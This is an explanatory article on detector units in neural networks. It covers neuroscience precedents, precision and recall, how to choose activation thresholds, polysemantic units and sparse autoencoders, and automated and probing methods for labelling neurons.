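# Detector units in deep networks: finding them, setting their thresholds and telling them from other units

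## What a detector unit is

A detector unit is a part of a neural network that responds strongly when one kind of input pattern is present and weakly when it is absent. Researchers have reported such units for lamps and buses in image classifiers, and for single letters in networks that process words. A trained network is a very long list of numbers, so a correct plain-language label for a unit helps people work out what the network does. Incorrect labels are easy to produce and mislead people.

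Here, a unit is anything in a network that gives one number, called its activation, for each input or each position in the input. It can be a single neuron, a channel in a convolutional network (a small filter that the network applies at every place in an image), or a direction, meaning a fixed weighted sum of many neurons. The property that a unit supposedly detects is its pattern, which many papers call a "concept". To test whether the unit detects its pattern, researchers run the network on a probe dataset, a collection of inputs labeled for the pattern, and record the activation on each input.

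One image example is a channel in the fifth layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes how Zhou and colleagues collected the 60 images that activated the channel most strongly and asked people what the critical patch of each image showed. People answered "lamp" in 84% of cases, and Zhou and colleagues called the channel a lamp detector. The probe dataset was a large set of photographs, the activation was the channel's response to each photograph, and the pattern was "lamp".

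The text example comes from a small recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries an internal state forward. Bowers and colleagues trained it to recall series of words, then recorded each unit's activation for each word. Unit 113 was selective for the letter "j". The words were the probe dataset, and the pattern was the presence of a "j".

Some units are general-purpose, meaning they help process many kinds of input but do not detect any particular pattern. Each still has inputs that activate it most, and a person who looks only at those may well find something they have in common.

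### Where the idea came from

The idea of a detector unit is older than deep networks. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve while moving objects around the inside of a grey metal hemisphere in front of the eye. Earlier physiologists had mostly used spots of light, but Lettvin's group wanted to try things a frog would eat or flee from. They sorted the fibres into four main groups by what made them fire: sharp edges, small dark objects with a curved outline, moving edges, and dimming.

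The fibres for small curved objects got the most attention. When the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers through such a fibre's field of view, it did not respond. When they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, it responded well. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together, the response disappeared. The authors admitted to being tempted by the name "bug perceivers". (Horace Barlow had described cells in the frog's retina as "bug detectors" in 1953, according to Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, but few people noticed.)

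Lettvin and colleagues also stated a rule for naming. They assumed that a fibre measures how much a stimulus contains of the quality that excites the fibre most, and they named that quality. Researchers still name units in artificial networks this way, from the inputs with the highest activations. The rule alone provides weak evidence because it ignores inputs that excite the unit less than maximally. The frog study had stronger evidence than the rule requires, because it also showed that a photograph of grass produced no response, which supports the naming as much as the response to the fly does.

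In the same year, *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959) reported cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats that responded to bars of light at particular angles. One cell responded strongly to a narrow vertical slit and not at all to a horizontal one. As the experimenters turned the slit towards the vertical, responses appeared and rose quickly to a maximum. The cell also fired weakly to a small round spot in the middle of its field. So even a textbook detector has graded activations, and somebody has to decide how much activation counts as a detection.

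Some cells respond to edges, and others further on respond to more complicated shapes, so perhaps some cell responds to one particular person. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed this seriously in 1967 and called such cells "gnostic" units. Around 1969 Lettvin, apparently unaware of Konorski, told his students a tall story about a surgeon who removes every cell that responds to a patient's mother and then moves on to "grandmother cells", which became the common name. The opposing view is ensemble coding, in which many cells each respond a little differently and the pattern across all of them identifies the grandmother. Gross, whose own laboratory found cells in monkeys that respond selectively to faces, concluded that most reported face cells are not grandmother cells in the strict sense, because even the most selective usually fire, more weakly, to a variety of faces.

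The debate has been hard to settle partly because the term "grandmother cell" was used loosely. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, notes that authors used it both for a cell that responds to one's own grandmother and for a cell that responds to grandmothers in general, often without distinguishing the two. The same recordings could support one and refute the other.

Researchers also disputed whether such cells have any causal effect. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) argues that they don't, and cites the absence of any reported patient who lost the ability to recognise a single, highly familiar object. If one cell did the recognising, damage to it should sometimes cause exactly that loss. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive because, as Gross points out, the original idea allowed for many grandmother cells with the same response, so losing one or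 two might change nothing. The question is easier to study in artificial networks, because researchers can set any unit's activation to zero or to its average (an ablation) and see how the output changes.

### Counting firings against the pattern

Once there is a rule for when a unit counts as firing, every input in the probe dataset falls into one of four boxes. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 images, of which 50 contain a lamp, and the unit fires on 60. (The counts are invented.)

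| | Lamp present | Lamp absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 40 hits | 20 false alarms | 60 |
| Unit does not fire | 10 misses | 930 correct rejections | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The unit plays the part of a classifier here, and the labels count as the truth. Four quantities follow:

- Precision is the share of firings in which the pattern is present: 40/60, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of pattern cases on which the unit fires: 40/50, or 80%. Other names for it are hit rate and sensitivity.
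- The false-positive rate is the share of inputs without the pattern on which the unit fires: 20/950, or about 2%.
- The base rate is the share of all inputs that contain the pattern: 50/1,000, or 5%.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If lamps were ten times rarer, so that 10,000 images contained only 50, the unit would produce 40 hits and about 209 false alarms at the same recall and false-positive rate. Its precision would fall from 67% to 16%. A unit with a seemingly negligible false-positive rate can therefore be wrong most of the time it fires. This problem is common because many interesting patterns are rare.

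Papers sometimes use these names differently. Gale and colleagues, for instance, define "false alarm rate" as the false-positive rate above, but the figures they report under that name are the share of firings that are wrong, which is one minus precision. In the lamp table, the false-positive rate is 2% and the share of firings that are wrong is 33%.

### Activation threshold and score cutoff

Researchers use two numbers to decide whether a unit is a detector. The activation threshold is the activation above which the unit counts as firing, and it determines which box each input falls into. The score cutoff is the minimum overall match with the pattern that a unit needs to be called a detector. For the AlexNet lamp channel, the threshold was whatever activation separated the 60 strongest images from the rest, and the cutoff was a precision above 75%. The counts depend on the threshold but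 not on the cutoff, which affects only whether the unit is called a detector.

For *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded neurons in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted for clinical reasons. One neuron in the hippocampus fired to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and was nearly silent for almost everything else. To count as a response, a neuron's firing had to pass an activation threshold of five standard deviations above its resting average and include at least two spikes.

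To decide whether a neuron represented a particular person, they used a separate measure that does not depend on any single choice of threshold. They lowered the threshold from high to low and plotted recall against the false-positive rate, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Lowering the threshold can only add firings, so neither rate can fall. The area under the curve is about 0.5 for a unit whose activations are unrelated to the pattern, and 1 for a unit that perfectly separates inputs with the pattern from inputs without it. A neuron passed this score cutoff if its area was larger than the areas for all 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures.

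### How good a match is good enough

Researchers' standards for calling a unit a detector vary widely in strictness. The strictest in common use requires every case that contains the pattern to activate the unit more than any case that doesn't. Units that meet this standard are called "localist", and for each of them some threshold gives 100% precision and 100% recall. Bowers and colleagues reported many such units, for letters and for words, in recurrent networks that had to recall a series of words, but not in networks that learned letters or words one at a time. Bowers's definition of localist coding, which *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes, also requires that the unit not directly contribute to representing anything else, which activations alone cannot establish.

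Gale and colleagues, who found no localist units in the hidden layers of AlexNet, describe a middle standard. A unit must have some threshold at which its hits outnumber both its misses and its false alarms, so that recall and precision both exceed 50%. The lamp unit in the table passes, with 40 hits, 10 misses and 20 false alarms. Requiring both at once matters because almost any unit can achieve high recall if the threshold is low enough, and quite a few can achieve high precision if only a handful of inputs exceed the threshold.

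The loosest standard is that a unit matches the concept better than chance. Suppose a unit fires on 200 of the 1,000 images, and 20 of those contain lamps. Firing at random would give about 10, so the unit does twice as well as chance, and the difference is unlikely to be luck. But 90% of the images it fires on have no lamp, and it misses 60% of the lamps. Its firing is related to lamps, perhaps because it responds to a shape that lamps often have, but I expect few people mean this by "lamp detector".

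Whether a unit counts as a detector also depends on the labels and on the probe dataset. The Aniston neuron had an ROC area of 1.00, which is the localist standard, on a set of 87 pictures. Quian Quiroga and colleagues obtained that figure by taking seven pictures of Aniston alone as the pattern and counting pictures of her with Brad Pitt, to which the neuron did not respond, as pictures without the pattern. If the pattern had been "Aniston is in the picture", the pictures with Pitt would have counted as misses. A perfect score on 87 pictures also does not rule out many false alarms on other pictures. A later review, *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, reports that the neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

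Gale and colleagues treat the question of how selective a unit must be to be called an "object detector" as ultimately "a terminological point". This seems right as far as it goes, since two researchers can agree on every count in the table and still disagree about the word. But Gale and colleagues add that the word suggests something better than a unit that finds 8% of its pattern cases before the first false alarm. The practical remedy is to report the standard, the precision and the recall along with the label.

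### Polysemantic units, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated patterns. Brain recordings contain possible examples. Quian Quiroga and colleagues found 51 units that represented a particular person or thing, and eight of them responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object. In the lamp table, the 20 false alarms might be unrelated images, or they might all be umbrellas. Precision for lamps is 67% either way, but if they are all umbrellas, the unit is responding reliably to a second pattern, and "noisy lamp detector" is the wrong description. If lamps produce the highest activations, a researcher who looks only at the top images will miss the umbrellas.

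Superposition is one explanation for why such units exist. A layer with 500 neurons has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these to store more features than the layer has dimensions, at the price of some interference, and the price is low when few features are active at once. For single-unit claims this causes trouble in both directions. A neuron may activate because of features other than the one in its label, and a pattern that the network represents perfectly well may be spread over many neurons, so that no neuron passes as its detector. (The "superposition catastrophe" that Gale and colleagues discuss is a different problem, the ambiguous blend that results when a network activates the distributed patterns for several items together.)

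Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to undo this mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item, called a "feature" or "latent", is a direction in the layer, and most items have an activation of zero for any given input. A feature gives one number per position, so it is a unit like any other, and its hits, misses and false alarms need counting in the same way. Unlike a neuron, a feature also depends on the dictionary's size, how strongly training favours sparsity, and the data used to train the autoencoder, so two autoencoders for the same layer can divide up the same activations differently. One may have a single feature for lamps where the other has separate features for desk lamps and street lamps, and the recall of "the lamp feature" will then differ between them.

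## Finding candidate units

A single layer can have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and a sparse autoencoder can add more than 100,000 features, so nobody can check every unit against every pattern. To narrow the search, researchers either take a unit and ask what pattern it might detect, or take a pattern and look for units that might detect it.

### From a unit to a pattern

The usual method is to find the inputs in a probe dataset that activate a unit most and name what they have in common. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues did this in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2015) for five layers of two networks with the same design. One network learned to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 object categories. The other, which contains the lamp channel, learned without object labels to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries.

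A photograph contains many things, so Zhou and colleagues first worked out which part of it activated the unit. They covered a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, recorded how much the activation changed, and repeated this at about 5,000 positions per image. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, the region that affected the activation was about 72 pixels across on average, although the architecture allows up to 195. They then cropped the images to these regions and showed online workers the 60 that activated each unit most strongly. The workers named the common theme in their own words and marked the images that did not fit. To check their work, Zhou and colleagues mixed in three images with strongly negative scores, which workers had to reject before they could submit.

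A unit's precision is the share of the 60 images that fit its name. About 60% of the units in each layer passed the 75% cutoff. In the scene network, a "legs" unit reached 96%, while units for pool tables (70%) and shrubs (54%) did not pass. Of the 256 units in that network's last convolutional layer, 141 detected objects. Fifteen of these detected buildings, nine detected people, and six each detected a particular type of lamp. The object network had 15 units for dogs and several more for parts of dogs, but Zhou and colleagues found fewer object detectors in it overall, even though its training labels were objects.

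Object detectors probably appear in the scene network because objects help to tell scenes apart. Across object classes, the number of units detecting an object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the most informative one for recognising a scene, but at only 0.54 with how often it appeared in the images. A researcher who knows a network's task can therefore reasonably guess which patterns to look for.

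With a probe dataset of about 200,000 images, however, the top 60 are only 0.03% of the data, and a precision above 75% on them doesn't measure recall. The workers also judged the fit on the same 60 images that had suggested the name, so a name that happened to suit those images would score well. For this reason, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) recommend in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that a unit be named on one dataset and the name scored on another.

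### Synthesised preferred images

A photograph of a lamp usually also contains a wall, a table and a patch of warm light, and any of these could be activating the unit. Researchers can try to find out which by synthesising an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible. They start from random noise and calculate, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the activation. They then change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeat this many times. Without constraints the result tends to look like static, so they penalise unnatural images or search only among images that a separate image-generating network can produce. If the final image for the lamp unit contains lampshade shapes and no walls or tables, the unit is probably responding to the shade.

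Synthesis can also produce inputs that a dataset doesn't contain. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of neurons in the monkey visual system, notes that experiments with hundreds to thousands of stimuli may miss the input a neuron responds to best.

However, a synthesised image shows only one way to activate the unit very strongly. If a unit responds to both lamps and umbrellas, the image may contain only lamps, or an unrecognisable mixture. It also gives no information about the ordinary activations that make up most of the unit's firing. Somebody still has to interpret the image, which is why Gale and colleagues included people's interpretations of such images among the measures they compared.

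The procedure is harder to apply to text because a slightly altered word is usually not another word. Researchers who study language models mostly use real text or have a second model write test texts.

### Automatic naming by language models

People can't name hundreds of thousands of units by hand, so researchers now use language models to do it. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, trace the approach to Bills and colleagues, who in 2023 had GPT-4 describe a neuron in the older, smaller GPT-2 XL from texts that strongly activated the neuron. A language model then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token (a word or piece of a word). The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more.

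Later procedures are similar. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) gives a language model up to five of a feature's top inputs and has it complete the sentence "this neuron activates for ...". The model then uses its description to sort held-out positive examples from random inputs. The held-out examples avoid the circularity in Zhou and colleagues' procedure. But the instructions require a specific description and forbid hedging, so the model is likely to produce a confident name even for five inputs with nothing in common. Random inputs are also easy to reject, so a description that is too broad can pass. If the feature detects desk lamps, "indoor scenes" may separate its top inputs from random photographs quite well.

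Some instructions guard against particular errors. The naming prompt in *ADAG* (2026) includes a reminder that a neuron's activation on a word depends only on earlier text, so the description must not rely on anything that comes later. (A person reading a whole passage can easily forget this.)

Another common fault is vagueness. *NeuronScope* (2026) quotes an automatic description of a neuron that supposedly responds to "is", "be" and "it" in "explanations, descriptions, instructions, or potentially passive voice and idiomatic expressions". That description covers a large part of written English. Sometimes a unit has no good name because it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in a small Gemma model that responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and another that responds to mathematical notation and everyday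 prose. The automatic descriptions of these neurons scored 0.79 and 0.93, so a high score does not rule out polysemanticity.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, treat the first explanations of a feature as hypotheses to test. GPT-5 writes four possible explanations of a sparse feature from the ten texts that activate it most strongly. For each explanation, it writes a new text that should activate the feature, and the system measures whether the text does. GPT-5 then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation, or keeps it and tries another text.

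One feature in the model Qwen3-4b shows why this helps. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues sparse features, described it as detecting English negative contractions with "n't". The feature responded to "can't", but its activation was zero when the system tried "won't" and "don't". The top texts presumably contained many uses of "can't", so a person looking only at those texts would find "n't" in all of them and have no reason to choose the narrower description.

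Han and colleagues compared their explanations with Neuronpedia's on ten features from each of four layers in three models. They first measured how reliably a model could use an explanation to write new text that activated the feature. Their explanations scored higher in every layer, in one case 0.67 against 0.12. They also measured how well an explanation predicted activations on text the explainer had not used, and there the gains were smaller, with a tie in one layer. One would expect this difference, since their system tests its explanations by writing texts that should activate the feature.

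Top texts can also miss short triggers that are rare in the corpus. The system in *From Input to Output* (2026) can place every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and record which ones activate the feature. This method would still miss a feature that fires only after a paragraph of legal text.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron using its weights, which avoids the choice of top texts. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe features directly. They found that a model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it. But their training examples come from existing interpretability methods, so a trained explainer could also learn those methods' mistakes.

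### From a pattern to units

The other search begins with labelled inputs, some that contain the pattern and some that don't. The simplest approach is to average each unit's activation within each group and rank the units by the difference. If the pattern is French text, a unit that averages 3.0 on French text and 0.5 on other text has a difference of 2.5. The ranking is fast to compute, but a few extreme activations can produce a large difference between two groups that otherwise overlap almost completely.

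*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) combines this ranking with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from a layer's activations. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in the layer, so it may predict the label well by adding up weak evidence from thousands of neurons, none of which is a detector. Gurnee and colleagues limit the probe to at most k neurons and call this sparse probing.

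Trying every set of k neurons soon becomes impossible as k grows, because a layer of 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million pairs and nearly ten quadrillion sets of five. Gurnee and colleagues first keep only the neurons with the largest differences in average activation. For small k, they then find the provably best set among those with an optimisation method. For larger k, they train a probe, drop the neurons with the smallest weights, and retrain until k remain. They tested more than 100 patterns in seven language models and scored each probe on held-out data with F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high.

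With k = 1, the probe is a threshold on one neuron. The neuron's activation might be low when the pattern is present, so the sign needs checking before the neuron is called a detector. If k = 1 scores about as well as k = 10, one neuron is enough to predict the label on this dataset, whereas a steep rise in score with k means that no single neuron is enough.

A steep rise can have several causes, which the scores alone do not distinguish. Suppose a layer has no good neuron for "athlete" but a few neurons together predict it well. The layer may have separate neurons for football players, baseball players and so on, in which case usually only one of them fires for each athlete. Or it may store "athlete" in superposition, with several polysemantic neurons firing together. Checking which neurons fire at the same time can distinguish these two cases. It does not help with combinations such as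 "living female soccer player", which a model could represent with one neuron each for "living", "female" and "soccer".

Gurnee and colleagues found a clearer example of superposition in three neurons from one layer. Each fired for the phrase "social security" and mostly did not fire when only one of the two words was present, but each also fired for many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination they observed.

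A good score at k = 1 does not prove that a neuron is a detector. In the tests with two-word phrases, many individual neurons distinguished the target phrase from its separate words almost perfectly, but also responded to a huge variety of other phrases in a larger collection of text. One such neuron responds to "prime factors", but when Gurnee and colleagues looked at its top 20 examples in ten billion tokens, 16 were the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". A label based on those examples would be completely different from one based on the phrase, and neither would fully describe the neuron.

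Sparse probing can also miss units. If two neurons carry the same information, a probe that uses one does not improve when the other is added, so the researcher has to remove the first and search again to find the second.

AI agents can now search for sparse features that match a given pattern. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 patterns, such as Portuguese text or tax filings, and a dictionary of 131,072 features. An agent could write up to 64 texts per request and see which features they activated before submitting one feature. Tan and colleagues then tested that feature on other texts, including close alternatives such as English text about Portuguese. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect separation, the best agent, which used Kimi K3, averaged 92.91 (an area under the ROC curve of about 0.96), while features chosen by experts averaged 98.92.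 The agents are fairly good at finding a candidate, but Tan and colleagues report that the agents often misinterpret their own measurements.

### Choices that change the result

The inputs without the pattern matter as much as those with it. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for a "politician" neuron. If the dataset contains only the names of politicians and other people, a neuron for all political content will look like a politician neuron. If it contains names of politicians and random words, a neuron for people in general will also look like one, because few random words refer to people. A better dataset would include both political text without politicians and people outside politics.

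Large numbers of easy negatives can hide a second pattern that a neuron responds to. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 score above 0.95 for scientific paper titles, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the non-title tokens to affect the overall statistics.

Researchers also have to decide whether to label whole inputs or single positions. A channel in the last convolutional layer of Zhou and colleagues' networks has 36 activations per image, one for each cell of a 6-by-6 grid, and a neuron in a language model has one per token. If the label applies to a whole image or text, they need to combine these activations into one number, which is called pooling. Suppose two units process a text of 100 tokens (the activations are invented):

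| | Maximum | Mean | Mean of three largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A: 9 on one token, 0 on the rest | 9 | 0.09 | 3 |
| Unit B: 2 on every token | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Unit A ranks first by maximum activation and last by mean activation. The maximum suits patterns that occur in one place, such as a name, and the mean suits properties of a whole text, such as its language. Tan and colleagues use the mean of the three largest activations because it is more stable than the maximum.

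The maximum also depends on the length of the text. If a unit has a 1% chance of firing by accident on each token, independently of the other tokens, a 20-token text has an 18% chance of at least one accidental firing and a 100-token text has a 63% chance. If the texts with the pattern are longer than the texts without it, a noisy unit can look like a detector.

The mean causes a different problem, because a neuron for French nouns can have the same mean activation over a French text as a neuron for French in general. Gurnee and colleagues used averages to find language neurons, then recorded the activation on every token to check which kind each one was.

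### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Top-activating examples can mislead even when they share an obvious pattern. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that represents a sentence as a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron, ran the model on about 625,000 sentences from four datasets, and looked at the ten sentences from each dataset that activated a neuron most.

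Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking objects out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Each set would support a confident label, but the three labels would be unrelated. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron they examined across the four datasets they used.

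Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked how often people find patterns in any ten sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the random sets. But when the researchers replaced the neuron with a random direction, both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets. A clear pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that the network uses this particular neuron to represent it.

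Their explanation is mostly geometric. BERT gives similar sentences similar lists of numbers, so sentences on one topic form clusters. The sentences furthest along any direction often come from the same cluster, so they share a topic whether or not the direction represents it. The four datasets also occupy largely separate regions, so the furthest sentences in the same direction belong to a different cluster in each dataset. Unusual sentences add to the effect. In the Quora data, the most distant 1% of sentences accounted for 48% of all top activations, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top sentence for 56 neurons. However, removing these outliers did not eliminate the illusion.

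Some directions were consistently related to the text. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed it in all four datasets, though this is still far more than chance would produce. A pattern found in one dataset may therefore be real, but it usually does not hold in all four.

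Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets. For neuron 221, a useful second dataset would include song questions from a source other than Quora, questions about films, statements about songs, and ordinary text. If the neuron responds only to the song questions, this supports the original label. If it responds to all questions with quoted titles, the label was too narrow. If many song questions fail to activate it, the label was wrong or described only part of what the neuron detects.

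A second dataset without any song questions is less informative, because some sentence will always rank highest, even if it activates the neuron only weakly. The size of the activations therefore matters. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ranges of a neuron's top ten activations in two datasets and found that they overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other cases, every top sentence from one dataset activated the neuron less than every top sentence from the other. The weaker sentences may just be the closest that dataset had to what the neuron detects.

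Even a large second dataset can miss a rare pattern. Gurnee and colleagues suggest looking at the strongest activations in text where the pattern should be absent. In text in other languages, their neuron for French text also fires on French names and words closely associated with France.

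## Choosing the activation threshold

A candidate unit can look like an excellent or a useless detector of a pattern, depending on the activation threshold researchers choose. Gale and colleagues give the example of unit fc6.1199 in AlexNet's sixth layer, which responds to Monarch butterflies. They recorded its activation on 721,536 photographs, of which 1,241 (0.17%) showed Monarchs.

If any activation above zero counts as firing, the unit fires on 94% of the Monarchs, but only about 1% of its firings are on Monarchs. If only the 60 strongest activations count, 59 of them are on Monarchs, so precision is 98%. But the unit then misses the other 1,182 Monarchs, so its recall is 5%.

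### The best threshold for given costs

Raising the threshold removes false alarms and adds misses. The best threshold depends on how bad each error is and how common the pattern is.

The likelihood ratio for an activation level measures how common that level is among inputs with the pattern relative to inputs without it. A ratio of 10 means that the level is ten times as common among inputs with the pattern.

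Suppose the unit counts as firing at this level. The expected cost comes from false alarms, and it equals (1 − base rate) × (how common the level is without the pattern) × (cost of a false alarm). If the unit does not count as firing, the expected cost comes from misses, and it equals (base rate) × (how common the level is with the pattern) × (cost of a miss). Firing is the cheaper choice when the second cost is larger than the first, which happens when

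likelihood ratio > (1 − base rate) / (base rate) × (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a miss)

The base-rate term is 19 for a pattern with a base rate of 5%, such as the lamps in the earlier table, and about 580 for the Monarchs. If both errors are equally bad, an activation should count as firing for Monarchs only if it is at least about 580 times as common among photographs of Monarchs as among other photographs.

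To turn this into a threshold, one needs to know how the activations are distributed. The simplest case is two normal distributions with the same variance, one for inputs with the pattern and one for inputs without it. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then a straight line. It is zero at the midpoint between the two means, and its slope is the distance between the means divided by the variance. Solving for the activation gives

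threshold = midpoint + (variance / distance between means) × ln(right-hand side of the rule above)

The threshold moves up from the midpoint between the unit's mean activations with and without the pattern when the pattern is rare, and down when missing the pattern is worse than a false alarm. Both shifts shrink as the means move further apart.

Suppose a unit's activations average 0 on photographs without a Monarch and 3 on photographs with one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. (The real unit's activations look different, since most of them are exactly zero.) These distributions overlap little, and the area under the ROC curve is 0.98. On Gale and colleagues' mix of photographs, the unit would perform as follows:

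| Threshold | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (midpoint) | 1,158 | 48,100 | 2% | 93% |
| 3.0 | 620 | 970 | 39% | 50% |
| 3.6 (best for equal costs) | 332 | 106 | 76% | 27% |
| 4.3 | 120 | 6 | 95% | 10% |

No threshold gives both high precision and high recall. Precision is under 39% at thresholds below 3.0, and recall is under 50% at thresholds above 3.0, so the unit does not meet Gale and colleagues' middle standard, which requires both to exceed 50%. For both to reach 90%, the means would have to be about 4.9 standard deviations apart.

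If misses and false alarms are equally bad, even the best threshold is only a modest improvement on ignoring the unit. It produces about 1,015 errors, while a unit that never fired would produce 1,241. If a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold would fall to about 2.9, with a recall of 56% and a precision of 31%.

A single threshold is the best rule only if the likelihood ratio keeps rising with activation. If a unit responds to Monarchs at medium activations and to something else at the highest ones, the ratio falls there, and researchers need to look at several ranges of activation separately.

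### Thresholds chosen from the labels

With a labelled dataset, researchers can try many thresholds and keep the one with the best score. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) did this in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* to find a neuron that detects faces in a network trained on unlabelled frames from ten million YouTube videos. For each neuron, they tried 20 equally spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation on 37,000 test images and scored each threshold by accuracy, the share of all images classified correctly. The best neuron reached 81.7%. Since 13,026 of the images showed faces, a neuron that never fired would have scored 64.8%.

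Le and colleagues chose the neuron and the threshold on the same images they used to compute the score, which tends to inflate the score. But when they applied the same procedure to alternatives, the best neuron in the untrained network scored 67.0% and the best of 100,000 simple filters scored 74.0%, so selection explains little of the result. When they removed images with faces from the training data, the best neuron's score fell to 72.5%, which is good evidence that the original neuron learned something about faces.

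The neuron's accuracy of 81.7% is weaker evidence that it is a face detector, because accuracy alone does not determine precision or recall. This accuracy means about 6,770 errors. If they were all misses, recall would be 48% and precision 100%. If they were all false alarms, recall would be 100% and precision 66%. The true figures are somewhere between these extremes.

The threshold that gives the highest accuracy on a test set is the best choice when false positives and misses are equally bad and the pattern is as common as it is in that test set. In Le and colleagues' test set, 35% of the images were faces, but a standard face detector found faces in less than 3% of patches from the training images. Suppose the neuron's recall is 81.7% and its false-positive rate is 18.3%, which fits the reported accuracy. Its precision would be 71% on the test set, but 12% on images of which 3% show faces.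 Accuracy is nearly useless for very rare patterns, because a unit that never fired would be right on 99.8% of the Monarch dataset.

Equally spaced thresholds can also miss the range where most of a neuron's activations lie. If almost all the activations are between 0 and 4 but one is 100, the lowest of the 20 thresholds is already above 4. Placing the thresholds at percentiles of the activations avoids this.

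Informedness is recall minus the false-positive rate. It is 0 for a unit whose firing is unrelated to the pattern and 1 for a perfect detector. The lamp unit in the earlier table has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%, so its informedness is 0.78. Neither rate depends on how common the pattern is, so researchers can compare informedness across patterns with different base rates.

A drawback of informedness is that the threshold that maximizes it also ignores the base rate. That threshold lies where the likelihood ratio is 1, which in the worked example is the midpoint, 1.5. By the cost rule, it is the right threshold for Monarchs only if a miss is about 580 times as bad as a false alarm.

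For unit fc6.1199, the threshold that maximises informedness gives a value of 0.82, and Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the photographs above it are not Monarchs. (By their own counts, the share is slightly lower, at most about 98.7%.) Across all the units they analysed, the lowest such share was 96%. Much of this high error rate follows from the choice of threshold, though they present it as evidence that AlexNet has no object detectors. In the normal example, with the threshold at the midpoint between the means, the means would have to be almost six standard deviations apart for even half of the firings to be correct. Their measurements of recall at a fixed precision are better evidence, because the threshold could be raised as far as necessary to reach that precision.

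To measure that, they set a minimum precision of either 100% or 95%, lowered the threshold as far as that minimum allowed, and recorded the recall. At 100% precision, no unit's recall exceeded 8%. One mislabelled photograph near the top of the ranking can bring a unit's recall close to zero at that setting. The 95% minimum tolerates a few such mistakes.

Choosing a threshold that gives a set precision is sensible for someone who wants to rely on the unit when it fires. But if only three photographs exceed the threshold, the unit can reach 100% precision by luck, so researchers should also require a minimum number of firings. The measured precision also holds only for data with the same base rate of the concept.

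### Thresholds chosen without labels

Labeling examples takes a lot of work, and a researcher who wants to test a unit against a thousand patterns may prefer one threshold for all of them. A simple choice is the value that only a fixed share of the unit's activations exceed. Gale and colleagues' top 60 are about 0.008% of their photographs, while Network Dissection, a method for image networks, uses the top 0.5% of activations. This rule makes every unit fire equally often, whatever the scale of its activations, so it is convenient for comparing thousands of units.

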